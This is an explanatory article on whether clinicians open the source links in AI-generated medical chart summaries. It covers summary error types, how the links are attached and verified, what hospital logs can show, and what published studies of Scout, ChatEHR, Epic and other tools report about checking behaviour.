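# Whether clinicians open the source links in AI chart summaries

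## What is a source link in an AI chart summary, and what does checking one involve?

A chart summary is a short text in which a language model condenses a patient's medical record, or chart. A single electronic chart can hold hundreds or thousands of notes (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025, *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*). Many summaries now carry source links, which are clickable references from a statement in the summary to the note, result or passage it came from. A doctor who reads that a patient stopped a drug in March can click the link to see what the cardiologist wrote at the time. The links protect the patient only if someone opens them and notices when the source contradicts the summary.

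Clinicians read these texts at several points in a patient's care. *AI for Clinicians*, from Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records, lists the main ones: a summary of recent notes before an outpatient visit, an overview of a patient already in hospital, a draft of a nurse's end-of-shift handover note, and a draft account of the stay at discharge. Verma and colleagues built theirs for admission, when a doctor often has to learn the history of a patient they have never met. A doctor who treated the patient all week can check a discharge draft against memory, but someone meeting the patient for the first time cannot. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, observe that such a reader may struggle to tell a rare but true detail from a mistake by the model.

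Epic told customers in February 2026 that clinicians were using its Insights summaries more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times the November 2025 level, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026). By August, the company counted over 300 healthcare organisations using its summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). These figures come from Epic, which did not define a "use", and a summary that appears on a screen may go unread. Epic's *Real results right now* (2026) gives a figure of more than 85% of customers, but this covers all of the company's AI features, not just summaries.

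### What a summary can get wrong

Some errors are inventions. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), reviewers compared GPT-written summaries with the original notes. They found eleven cases of invented follow-up details, including rheumatology and neurology appointments that were not in the note. They also found fifteen cases in which the model had filled in words blacked out for privacy, an error it would have little chance to make with live hospital notes.

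Other errors distort real information from the chart. In the same review, a summary reported a negative HINTS examination, a bedside test of eye movements in dizzy patients, as positive. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a cardiology note recorded severe aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but the summary called it moderate. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, the model correctly reported that a diabetes drug had been increased but wrongly attributed the change to worsening control of the disease. The doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet taken place.

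A summary can also repeat outdated information. Williams and colleagues list two cases in which the model presented an interim plan as the final one. In one of them, the actual final plan was that the patient was safe to go home. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues manually checked the output of a record-search tool at Duke Health and also found statements based on older documents that newer ones contradicted.

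AI summaries can also omit information, and clinicians seem to encounter omissions more often than invented content. In August and September 2024, Kahl and colleagues asked ten physicians at UC San Diego to try Epic's built-in summary tool on recent patient records. The physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries; 46 comments concerned missing information and five concerned hallucinated or erroneous content. An error rate cannot be calculated from these counts because they only include problems the physicians chose to mention. The tool was also weak by present standards. It used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments), so some notes were left out. That limit does not explain every omission, however, as one physician pointed out that a patient's kidney transplant work-up was missing from the summary even though the tool had summarised the note containing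 it.

Developers added links mainly because AI summaries can invent or distort information. Verma and colleagues cite the risk of hallucination. Gao and colleagues hoped links would make verification easier for the reader and also prevent some errors, because the tool has to tie each claim to a piece of the record. Kahl and colleagues write that the physician is responsible for verifying the summary and would be liable for acting on a wrong one. But a summary is meant to save time, and a reader who traced every sentence back to the chart would save little. Links are meant to make checking quick enough that clinicians can do it selectively.

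### Kinds of link

The simplest link leads to a whole document. Verma and colleagues ended each summary with a list of references giving the identifier, type and date of every note. The eight physicians who tried the summaries valued the references, but some asked for a box to appear when they hovered over a statement, so they wouldn't have to scroll to the bottom each time. After opening the right note, the reader still has to find the relevant line, and a clinical note can run to several pages.

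Parambath and colleagues designed their click-to-inspect interface to remove that search. Clicking any sentence in the summary opens the note alongside the summary, scrolls to a matching sentence and highlights it. Clinicians who tested the interface with synthetic charts rated it highly usable, though all three authors hold equity in Abstractive Health, which developed it.

Scout, the Duke tool, uses what its developers call evidence cards. A clinician types a request, such as a summary of a patient's kidney function since the last visit, and each claim in the answer carries a citation. For a note, the card shows the span of text that the model used, so the clinician doesn't have to look for it. A citation can also lead to a single data point, such as a laboratory value. Because the extract from a note is short, the clinician may miss context in the surrounding text.

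### How software attaches the links

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, distinguish two methods of adding citations to a model's text. In generation-time citation, the model writes the text and citations in one pass. In post-hoc citation, the model drafts the text first, and a later step adds or verifies the citations. Across four public datasets, the researchers found a trade-off between citation coverage and correctness under both methods, and citation quality depended mainly on how well the system retrieved the right material.

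Scout adds citations as it writes its answer. It keeps the unique identifier of each note or result it collects, and the identifier becomes a link in the answer. These links are only as reliable as the model's labelling. *C²-Cite* (2026), a technical paper, describes citing during generation as efficient but dependent on how precisely the model follows the citation format in its instructions. Of six Scout claims that Gao and colleagues classed as unsupported in a hand-checked sample, two were correct but lacked a proper citation.

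The click-to-inspect interface takes the post-hoc route. The system already knows which note each summary sentence came from, so software has only to find the best sentence within that note. It splits the note into sentences and turns each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places sentences of similar meaning close together. It does the same with the summary sentence, *s*, and compares it with each candidate, *c*, by cosine similarity:

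cos(*s*, *c*) = (*s* · *c*) / (|*s*| |*c*|)

The score approaches 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The software links to the candidate with the highest score. It classifies the summary sentence as "verified" if that score is 0.70 or above and "unverified" if it is lower, but an unverified sentence is still clickable.

Suppose a summary contains this invented sentence: "The patient stopped taking apixaban in March after a gastrointestinal bleed." Apixaban is a blood thinner. The cardiology note behind it has three sentences, with scores made up for illustration:

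| Sentence in the note | Similarity to the summary sentence |
|---|---|
| "Apixaban held in March after GI bleed." | 0.84 |
| "Restarted 2 April at 2.5 mg twice daily." | 0.41 |
| "No chest pain or breathlessness today." | 0.12 |

The software picks the top row and counts the summary sentence as verified because 0.84 exceeds 0.70. A doctor who clicks the link sees a highlighted line that agrees with the summary. But the patient is taking the drug again, which is the fact that matters for today's prescription. That fact is on the next line, which isn't highlighted because the interface marks only one sentence for each statement.

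A high score means that two texts have similar meanings, which doesn't guarantee that one supports the other. "Severe aortic stenosis" and "moderate aortic stenosis" differ by one word, so two sentences containing them could well pass the threshold. For this reason, the fact-checker in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) tests negation, numbers and the order of events separately, and uses cosine similarity as only one of several tests. A true statement might also score poorly. Parambath and colleagues did not expand abbreviations before matching, so a statement about bypass surgery might not match a note that has only "CABG x3". They chose the 0.70 threshold after clinicians on the project had reviewed matches, and they say that nobody has formally validated it. "Verified" here means that the score passed this threshold,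 not that a person compared the two texts.

### The steps of one check

Checking a statement means comparing it with its source, whether or not the clinician clicks a link. A clinician who does use the link notices a statement worth checking, clicks, finds the source passage, compares the two, and returns to the summary.

Noticing is the least visible of these. A clinician will check a wrong statement only if something about it seems odd or important, and "moderate aortic stenosis" looks like an ordinary finding. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss errors that one's own review would have found, makes the problem worse. A fluent summary with a link on every sentence may even look as if someone has already checked it.

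A clinician may not open a link because it is missing, as with the two uncited Scout claims, or because it is at the foot of a page that a busy reader doesn't finish. If the link opens a whole document, the relevant passage is hard to find. Highlighting makes the search quick, but it doesn't help if the software highlights the wrong sentence.

Comparing a summary with its source takes judgement even when both texts are in view. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) gave two internal medicine clinicians 300 sentences from hospital notes, each beside the summary of the stay, and asked whether the summary stated the sentence's content directly, reflected it indirectly or did not relate to it. The clinicians' agreement had a weighted kappa of 0.647, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They worked from note to summary, the reverse of a link check, but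 made the same kind of decision. A reader's judgement that a source backs a statement, whether or not it does, is called perceived support. Readers can also miss support that exists. In the apixaban example, a hurried reader would find support in the highlighted line and read no further.

Comparing a summary with its linked source may not reveal that a fact is outdated. The link opens an old note that matches the summary, but there is no link to the newer note showing that the fact has changed. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) groups outdated information with missing information because in both cases the system failed to bring the right part of the record into its answer.

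A clinician who finds an error by checking a link must then return to the summary, remember the correction, resume reading where they stopped, and decide whether one error is reason to distrust the rest.

Source links don't help a reader look for omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no sentence to click. Lin and colleagues note that omissions offer no fixed set of claims to verify; somebody has to read the chart, decide what matters and check whether the summary includes it. Their software imitates that process. It learned from summaries written by clinicians which sentences in a record tend to be worth including, and it flags the highest-ranked ones that a new summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 hospital stays summarised by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting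 those that at least one of them confirmed. A reader who opened every link in those summaries could still have missed them all, unless they happened to see one while reading around a linked passage.

### What the records of use can show

Hospitals have two sources of evidence on whether clinicians take these steps. The record system's audit log lists who opened which part of which patient's record, and when. The AI tool's application log records user actions, which can include clicks on source links; Duke, for instance, logs all interactions with Scout. A check may appear in only one of these logs. If a doctor ignores the link and opens the cardiology note from the chart's menu, the audit log records it but the application log shows no click. Reading an evidence card inside the tool may be recorded only in the application log. Neither log records whether the doctor compared the summary with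 the source.

Click data also give two very different opening rates, depending on whether summaries or links are counted. Suppose a tool displays 100 summaries with 12 links each, and readers open one link in each of ten summaries. The rate per summary, the share of displayed summaries in which someone opened at least one link, is 10%. The rate per link, the share of all displayed links that someone opened, is 10 out of 1,200, or about 0.8%.

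## How often do clinicians open the links, according to hospital logs?

The main published accounts of hospital summary tools don't report how often clinicians open the source links, either per summary or per link. Duke, Stanford, Penn Medicine, NYU Langone and a university hospital in Brussels have described tools in use or on trial, and between them they report users, tasks, costs, waiting times and ratings. A hospital or vendor may well have counted opened links without releasing the count. Readers can only guess at the rate indirectly, from published figures on how long clinicians spend in the chart and which errors they report.

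### From a click to a log entry

The application log records clicks on source links only if the tool's developers wrote code to record them. When a clinician selects a citation, that code sends a message to a server, which adds a row to the log. To calculate an opening rate, analysts need each row to identify the clinician, patient, summary, link and time. Links still work without this code, so an analyst who finds no openings can't tell from the log alone whether nobody clicked or the tool didn't record clicks.

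The record system keeps the audit log, so whether the log shows a click depends on where the source opens. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels whose links open documents in a tab inside Epic, where the audit log can list the access like any other. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evidence cards in Duke's Scout open within the tool. Scout has probably fetched the text already, in which case the click sends no new request to the record system.

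An audit log can also overstate how many notes clinicians open. For each question, the Brussels software retrieves up to 20 documents from the hospital's records, using an access token that Epic issues for that clinician and patient. If the log lists those retrievals under the clinician's name, an analyst could mistake them for notes the clinician opened.

Hover previews, which some physicians in Verma and colleagues' study requested, let a reader check a statement without clicking, so click logs would miss those checks. Developers can log hovers, but a pointer that crosses a citation on its way to the scroll bar triggers the same event. If they ignored hovers shorter than a second, for example, they would still count some idle pointers and would miss some fast readers.

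When a doctor opens a note from the chart's menu, the audit log shows the access but not the reason. She might have read yesterday's cardiology note even if the summary hadn't mentioned it. A hospital could estimate the summary's effect by comparing how often the same clinicians open such notes before similar visits, with and without a summary. Even then, a doctor who had already read the note could spot a discrepancy in the summary without opening the note again.

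A doctor who changed a prescription herself may recognise an error in the summary without opening the link, and neither log would record that. Clinicians may also open a link for reasons other than checking the summary, such as to copy a date or read more about a scan. The opening rate could therefore be higher or lower than the true rate of checking.

### One set of clicks, several rates

In a hypothetical example, a tool displays 1,000 summaries with 12 links each, or 12,000 links in all. Clinicians open 180 different links across 80 of the summaries. They therefore open at least one link in 8% of summaries (80 ÷ 1,000) and open 1.5% of all links (180 ÷ 12,000). A vendor could truthfully quote the higher rate and a critic the lower one from the same data.

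The rate per summary measures how often a reader opened any source, while the rate per link is closer to the chance that someone finds a particular mistake. If one of the 12 linked statements in every summary were wrong, and clinicians chose links without regard to content, they would open the source behind the wrong statement in 1.5% of summaries. They might open it more often if they chose statements that look odd, or less often if the errors look ordinary.

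Suppose that 50 clinicians each saw 20 of these summaries, and that one of them made 120 of the 180 openings by opening six links in every summary she saw. The other 49 together opened 60 links, each in a different summary.

| | All 50 clinicians | Without the heaviest user |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries displayed | 1,000 | 980 |
| Links displayed | 12,000 | 11,760 |
| Links opened | 180 | 60 |
| Summaries with an opened link | 80 | 60 |
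| Opening rate per summary | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| Opening rate per link | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Removing one clinician from the data cuts the rate per link by two thirds but the rate per summary by only about a quarter. If 15 of her colleagues made the remaining 60 openings, 34 of the 50 clinicians never opened a link. A hospital that published only the pooled 8% would hide this. Readers would also need to know how many clinicians opened at least one link and how much the rate varied among clinicians.

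When Yeh and colleagues ranked Scout's users by the number of tasks they ran per active day, the top fifth accounted for 59.0% of all tasks. Any rate of link opening pooled across tasks would therefore mostly reflect these heavy users, who may open links more or less often than others.

Testing could also distort the rate. At Duke, a team that wants to share a saved prompt with roughly 6 to 20 users must first evaluate at least 30 runs of it for accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety. The evaluators would presumably open many evidence cards, so Duke would have to exclude their test sessions to measure how often clinicians open the cards in ordinary care.

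Opening rates from different tools are hard to compare, even when the openings are counted correctly. Epic's tool at NYU Langone displayed a summary whenever a clinician opened a chart before a visit (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*), while Scout writes an answer only when someone asks for one. Clinicians probably ignore more of the automatic summaries, which lowers the opening rate. If they read only half of the 1,000 summaries in the invented example, the rate among those they read would be 16%.

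The number of links also depends on the design. Scout attaches citations to each claim, whereas the Brussels assistant lists the documents it consulted, which could include up to 20 from the hospital and 10 from outside. If only one of those 30 documents is relevant, a doctor who opens just that one has opened 3% of the links but may have checked everything she needed to.

### What the hospitals have published

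Duke has released the most detailed figures. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks on 37,002 patient records. Most of them, 1,768 people, first used it in the 29 days after 9 July 2026, when Duke offered the tool to 8,306 physicians and other providers, provided they took a short online course.

Scout's log records each task separately, including who ran it, which patient's record was searched, the answer and the sources cited. The raw export has 214 columns, which include a citation count, any feedback and the session's duration. From this log, Yeh and colleagues report adoption, repeat use, cost, response time and the kinds of task that people requested. They don't report how many evidence cards anyone opened, or whether any of the columns counts them. Duke therefore seems to have the denominator for a rate per link, which is the number of citations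 in each answer, but has not published the number of links opened. Session duration can't substitute for that number, because Yeh and colleagues use it to calculate response time, with a median of 39.9 seconds, so it appears to measure the wait for an answer and not the time spent reading it.

A single opening rate for all of Scout would also combine very different requests. Users asked for a summary or synthesis in about 40% of tasks (32,474), and in others for a single fact, a completed table or a draft note. One user asked only whether the patient was on immunotherapy, which might take one citation to answer, while a full medical history could need dozens. An opening rate for chart summaries should therefore be based only on the summary and synthesis tasks.

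Some Scout users tried to prevent errors through their instructions. In 12,567 tasks, or 15.6%, the prompt restricted the model to the chart or other supplied evidence, or forbade unsupported guesses. One user told it not to hallucinate or extrapolate. These prompts suggest their writers knew the risk, but giving the model an instruction is not the same as checking its answer. The count overstates how often anyone thought about the problem, because these instructions were most common in saved prompts, which users can reuse.

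Duke lets clinicians save a prompt for personal use without further testing, provided they validate the output each time. By the end of the study, users had run 752 saved prompts 15,322 times. Only two of those prompts had completed approval for use across the health system, and the rest remained with individuals or small groups. Yeh and colleagues don't publish any measure of whether clinicians validated the output as required.

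The Brussels hospital began with a one-month pilot in which 28 senior physicians held 482 conversations with the assistant. It then opened the tool to physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations. The list of sources beneath each answer is collapsed, so a reader has to expand it before choosing a document. The expanded list shows titles and dates, and a reader might see from these alone that, for example, the newest source is two years old. A thorough log would therefore count how often readers expand the list as well as how often they open a document.

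Griot and colleagues report neither. They count conversations, messages, types of request and ratings. The anonymised log they released contains only user codes and the start time of each conversation. Because so few clinicians rated the answers, Griot and colleagues suggest that future tools record indirect signs of quality, such as the time before a user's next question. How often users open sources could be another such sign.

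Stanford's early figures for ChatEHR can't be used to calculate how often clinicians opened source links, because the tool had none. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR as a chat window inside the record system that answers questions about one patient. Stanford offered it to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, in September 2025. By the time of the paper, 1,075 people had completed the training and the tool had handled over 23,000 sessions. Citations linking each fact to its exact place in the record were still planned.

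ChatEHR's session logs contained the data sources and time range the user selected, the questions, the answers and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. The training video stressed that users must verify answers before relying on them for decisions. To do this, users had to find the source in the chart themselves, and only the audit log could show that they had. Shah and colleagues warn that people may verify less as they get used to AI-generated text, and they recommend that hospitals monitor how often users view source documents. They don't report any such data themselves.

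Each fact in a summary from Penn Medicine's Chart Hero links to the progress note, imaging study or laboratory result it came from. About 70 clinicians were testing the tool in January 2026, according to *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient records* (Trang, 2026), an article from the health news site STAT. The article gives no figures on how often the testers used the links.

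Penn was also considering a second program to verify that each citation supports its statement. Yevgeniy Gitelman, who leads custom software at Penn's innovation centre, told Trang that this would slow the answers and might discourage people from using the tool. Penn still depended on clinicians to double-check the answers, and Gitelman didn't know when he would feel comfortable telling them they could stop.

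Epic counts more than 16 million summary uses a month, but this is a vendor's figure and doesn't measure how often clinicians open the links. NYU Langone and UC San Diego have published independent studies of Epic's tool. Neither study reports link openings, although both contain evidence that might seem like a proxy for them.

### Time spent in the chart

Checking summaries carefully should take time. Silberlust and colleagues measured how long clinicians at NYU Langone spent in chart review before and after they received Epic's summaries in November 2024. The 22 clinicians were volunteers, and most of the analysis covers the 17 with complete timing data. Their average review time fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds, which was not a statistically significant change (P = .22). Eleven clinicians became faster and six slower.

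Most of the saving came from the six clinicians whose reviews were longest at the start, above 3.4 minutes per visit. Their average fell from 5 minutes 58 seconds to 5 minutes 9 seconds, while the other 11 saved one second. The slow reviewers may have gained most because they had more reading to skip. But the study had no control group, and a clinician who happened to see unusually complicated patients in the autumn would probably have sped up by winter anyway. Silberlust and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, known as regression to the mean.

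Even a reliable saving in average review time wouldn't show whether anyone had checked the summaries. A doctor who skipped a one-minute note and opened two source links for 20 seconds each would save 20 seconds. A colleague who opened no links and skimmed the chart a little faster could save the same amount.

Longer reviews are just as hard to interpret, because they don't necessarily mean that clinicians were checking the summaries. Silberlust and colleagues suggest that the six clinicians who slowed down may have spent extra effort evaluating the AI's output, but also that the summaries may have arrived late or not fit how those clinicians work.

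In a survey one month after launch, five of the 22 clinicians (22.7%) said they sometimes skipped full-length notes because of the summary. This suggests that the summary had begun to replace the source for some clinicians, though the sample is small and the answers are self-reported. The finding also concerns full notes, and a clinician who skips a four-page note might still open a link to confirm one line of it.

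Scout's users described much larger savings. In a May 2026 survey of 100 people who had joined before the general launch, respondents reported saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient on chart review. Savings that large must come mainly from reading fewer documents or finding the right ones sooner. We can't tell which from the survey because Yeh and colleagues didn't connect the responses to the task logs. Some respondents also said that Scout had found information they had missed in their own review. Evidently they had read the chart as well as the answer at least those times, but no published count shows how often that happened.

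### Error reports

Epic's tool at NYU Langone let clinicians comment on each summary by choosing from a list of options, including one that said the references did not match the information in the summary. Clinicians gave feedback on 444 summaries, and nobody chose that one. A reader who never opens a reference is unlikely to discover that it's wrong, so the lack of complaints doesn't show that the references were accurate.

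The weight of this zero depends on how many people looked. Let *p* be the share of summaries with a mismatched reference, and let *n* be the number of summaries whose references a clinician actually opened and compared. If every such check would have exposed a mismatch and led to a report, the probability of receiving no reports is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest mismatch rate that is still reasonably compatible with zero reports:

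*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Silberlust and colleagues don't report *n*, so the table shows the result for several possible values. One is 36, which is 8% of the 444 summaries, the same rate as in the invented example above.

| Summaries with references checked | Highest mismatch rate compatible with zero reports |
|---|---|
| 444 | 0.7% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 0 | no limit |

If clinicians checked every summary, the absence of reported mismatches is strong evidence that the references were good, but if they checked only four, more than half of the summaries could have contained a bad reference. Both inferences are optimistic, because a clinician may open only one of several references in a summary, overlook a mismatch or not bother to report it.

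The same clinicians did report other errors, marking 13 summaries (2.9%) as containing inaccurate or invented information. One gave the wrong date for an endoscopy, and another said a patient was not taking an anticoagulant when they were. Someone must have compared these statements with the chart or with what they already knew. But several of the reports were mistaken, because the clinicians had overlooked accurate information in the summary. A count of complaints can therefore include false alarms as well as miss real errors.

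Most clinicians don't comment. In the Brussels pilot, the physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. After the hospital-wide launch, the proportion fell below 1%. Griot and colleagues attribute the low rate partly to time pressure and partly to answers good enough to need no comment. They suspect that the pilot volunteers were unusually engaged, so early feedback may overstate how readily clinicians report problems.

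Only one rating in the pilot was labeled "hallucination". The assistant had written that doctors were considering palliative care, and the physician objected that the notes didn't mention this, but added that it was true. To say this, the physician had to know both the patient's situation and what the record contained. The rating doesn't show whether he or she opened the listed sources, searched the chart or relied on memory.

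At Stanford, users' mostly positive ratings of ChatEHR gave little indication of how many unsupported claims a separate automated check would find. About 5% of users gave feedback, and two thirds of it was positive. Shah and colleagues also used software to split 719 summaries into short passages and retrieve the most similar parts of each patient's record, then used another language model to check whether the record supported each passage. It found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, and half of the summaries had at least two. The checking model can make mistakes, and some unsupported claims may have been trivial, so users who gave a thumbs-up weren't necessarily careless.

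Clinicians are especially unlikely to report plausible errors on a feedback form. In April 2026, clinicians at Duke evaluating a Scout prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses written in prose and added them up incorrectly. The results looked reasonable, and Yeh and colleagues report that only reviewers familiar with the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. These reviewers had also been asked to look for errors, unlike a doctor reading a summary while a patient waits. Duke corrected the prompt before clinicians used it in patient care.

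The physicians at UC San Diego were also looking for faults. Kahl and colleagues collected their feedback in a test environment before the hospital started using Epic's tool, so it doesn't show how they behaved during patient care. The physicians rated 133 of 208 summaries positively and 75 negatively, and some of the positive ratings came with written criticisms. The physician who caught the change from severe to moderate aortic stenosis cited the cardiology assessment and mentioned older heart scans discussed in another note. That physician had clearly consulted the source, but it isn't clear from the published comment whether they followed a link or opened the notes from the chart.

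## What do clinicians do with source links when researchers watch, and which statements do they check?

Researchers who watch a clinician read a summary can see things that hospital logs don't record, such as a pause over a dose or a second look at a note that is already open. Several teams have studied AI summaries and similar tools this way, but the main studies don't include a count of the source links participants opened. The closest figure is from a pilot in which eight physicians used an AI summary to answer about 70% of questions without consulting the record.

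### Checking by choice

Clinicians had the most freedom in the click-to-inspect study, where they could check as many or as few statements as they liked. Between November 2023 and January 2024, Parambath and colleagues held video calls of about 30 minutes with 46 medical students, residents and senior doctors. The summaries covered two invented patients, one with an ankle injury treated in an emergency department and one with several years of outpatient notes from different specialties. Participants thought aloud as they read, and a moderator asked why they checked particular statements.

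Participants liked the tool. They gave it an average of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire about ease of use. When asked to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the tool, 22 of the 46 participants answered 9 or 10 and six answered 6 or below. Its net promoter score, the percentage in the first group minus the percentage in the second, was 35.

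Neither score measures how often clinicians check statements, since a clinician can find a link easy to use and still seldom use it. Parambath and colleagues don't report how many statements participants opened, although they recorded every session on video and could presumably still count the clicks. They also didn't measure how long a check took or whether participants noticed errors. One participant said the tool "saves a lot of time", but this was an impression, and the study didn't time the same work without the tool.

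Participants also said that a single highlighted sentence was enough to verify a statement, which the researchers took as support for showing only one. But one sentence can seem like enough when it isn't, as in the apixaban example. Two of the study's three authors co-founded the company that makes the tool, so they had a commercial interest in hearing that the design worked.

Verma and colleagues came closer to counting checks, although their summaries had footnotes rather than clickable links. They asked eight physicians to answer 19 questions about each of eight real patients admitted with heart failure. The physicians had only the record for half of the patients, and an AI summary as well for the other half. The questions covered topics such as disease severity, test results and medications, and the physicians had 30 minutes per patient. They noted where they had found each answer, and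 were told to write "EHR" (electronic health record) if they had consulted the record at any point to verify the summary.

When they had a summary, the physicians relied on it alone for 69.5% of questions. The proportion varied widely by topic:

| Topic of the question | Summary alone | Record consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Past heart procedures | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| Dry weight (weight without excess fluid) | 82.7% | 17.3% |
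| Heart valve disease | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| All 19 questions | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Dose of diuretic (a drug that removes fluid) | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors (a type of heart drug) | 27.6% | 72.4% |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 29 completed questionnaires, so changing two or three answers could noticeably shift the figure for a single topic. The percentages also depend on physicians noting their sources accurately.

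The right-hand column is best read as an upper limit on checking, because the physicians also went to the record for reasons other than checking. Some summaries lacked information the physicians needed. One physician found the summaries rather long and sometimes went back to the record because its layout was more familiar. Another remembered having to convert a diuretic dose from tablets to its intravenous equivalent, which may have made that question harder to answer from the summary.

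Relying on the summary did not appear to make physicians' answers less accurate in this pilot. Of the answers they took from summaries, 88.0% were correct, compared with 86.4% of those they took from the record. But the physicians chose when to rely on the summary, and they may have used the record for harder questions.

### Checking under instruction

The randomised trial of Scout, the record-search tool at Duke, can't show how much clinicians check by choice because its protocol called for verification. Gao and colleagues recruited 20 doctors, nurses and other staff from seven clinical areas and gave each ten patient charts, making 200 cases. Each participant used Scout for five charts and the record alone for the other five, with the starting method chosen at random. The tasks resembled real work, such as preparing a cancer patient's history for a tumour board, a meeting where specialists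 discuss treatment, or listing what had changed since a kidney patient's last visit. The researchers excluded anyone who said they already knew the patients.

The average case took 9.67 minutes with the record alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout. According to the methods section, participants in the Scout condition had to verify their work in the tool or in the record. Their instruction sheet was looser. They could stop the clock when they felt comfortable having the work reviewed for further action, which, in the sheet's words, "may mean" looking over the answer and verifying it with the evidence cards or the record. Participants could therefore have interpreted this quite differently.

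The timings suggest that most participants checked only some of the claims. The five Scout outputs that Gao and colleagues examined by hand contained 187 claims, or about 37 each. If those outputs were typical, six minutes would leave just under ten seconds per claim, and participants also had to write a prompt, wait for the answer and complete a template in that time. The calculation doesn't rule out thorough checking, because a participant could check several claims at once by glancing at a single evidence card.

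Senior physicians then scored the finished work without knowing which tool had produced it. The average accuracy score was 8.28 out of 10 with Scout and 8.08 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result could mean that participants corrected a flawed draft or left a good one alone. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-ray reading, points out more generally that final decisions and self-reports can't show whether people returned to the original evidence.

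Participants rated their own performance slightly worse with Scout, by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, even though the evaluators found no loss of quality. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who find the facts themselves get to know the source material and feel surer of their answers. They also mention participants' brief training with the tool as a possible reason. If the first explanation is right, the evidence cards did not fully replace the confidence that comes from reading the chart. Lower confidence might have led some participants to check more, but the researchers don't report how many cards anyone opened.

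### Do some physicians check everything?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, concluded that physicians verify everything, even when the AI is accurate. They asked three physicians to review 24 draft reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. A language model wrote the drafts from medication lists, readings from home devices and short conversations with the patients. Each section appeared beside a graph of the relevant data, so the physicians could compare the two without clicking anything. Once approved, each report would go to the patient.

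The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the text and raised one minor concern. They also rated the time and effort each draft saved on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant the same as writing the report themselves. The average was 4.79, not significantly different from 5. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox": the drafts were good, but the physicians saved no time because they were responsible for the result and had to check all of it.

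The pilot doesn't establish that physicians checked the drafts against the graphs. Nobody recorded which statements they compared, and physicians rated the time saved instead of having it measured. They could have given a score near 5 because they checked everything, because the editing was fiddly or because the drafts didn't help much. Zhang and colleagues describe a typical workflow in which the physician skims the page from top to bottom and makes focused edits, which falls some way short of complete verification.

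In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a study of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, most GPs said they had to review and adjust almost every summary. But a GP who has just seen the patient can check the draft against their memory of the visit, which is quicker than opening an old note.

These doctors were also preparing documents they would be responsible for as authors. They had to approve the text, which gave them an obvious time to check it. The heart-failure physicians were reading a summary to answer questions, as a doctor might before seeing a patient, and did not have to approve each line. This difference may explain why the first group reported checking almost everything, while the heart-failure physicians took most answers from the summary. If so, people who read chart summaries will probably behave more like the heart-failure physicians.

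### Which statements clinicians choose

Participants in the click-to-inspect study said they wanted to verify selected statements, not every sentence. Parambath and colleagues report that participants focused on information that was clinically important, unexpected or likely to influence a decision. The paper doesn't list the statements participants opened, so it's impossible to tell how closely they kept to these criteria. It also doesn't break their choices down into drugs, diagnoses or dates.

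The heart-failure pilot suggests that physicians don't check a statement just because it is important. Doctors use dry weight to judge how much fluid to remove, yet the physicians took it from the summary alone more than four times in five. They did the same with heart valve disease, a diagnosis that can change treatment. They were much more likely to consult the record about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, such as an allergy or earlier kidney failure.

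Verma and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A physician can accept a procedure or a weight that appears in the summary, but if the summary mentions no contraindication, either the patient has none or the software missed it. The physician has to search the record to find out. Source links don't reveal omissions, so they would often not have helped these physicians check for contraindications, which was their most common reason for returning to the record.

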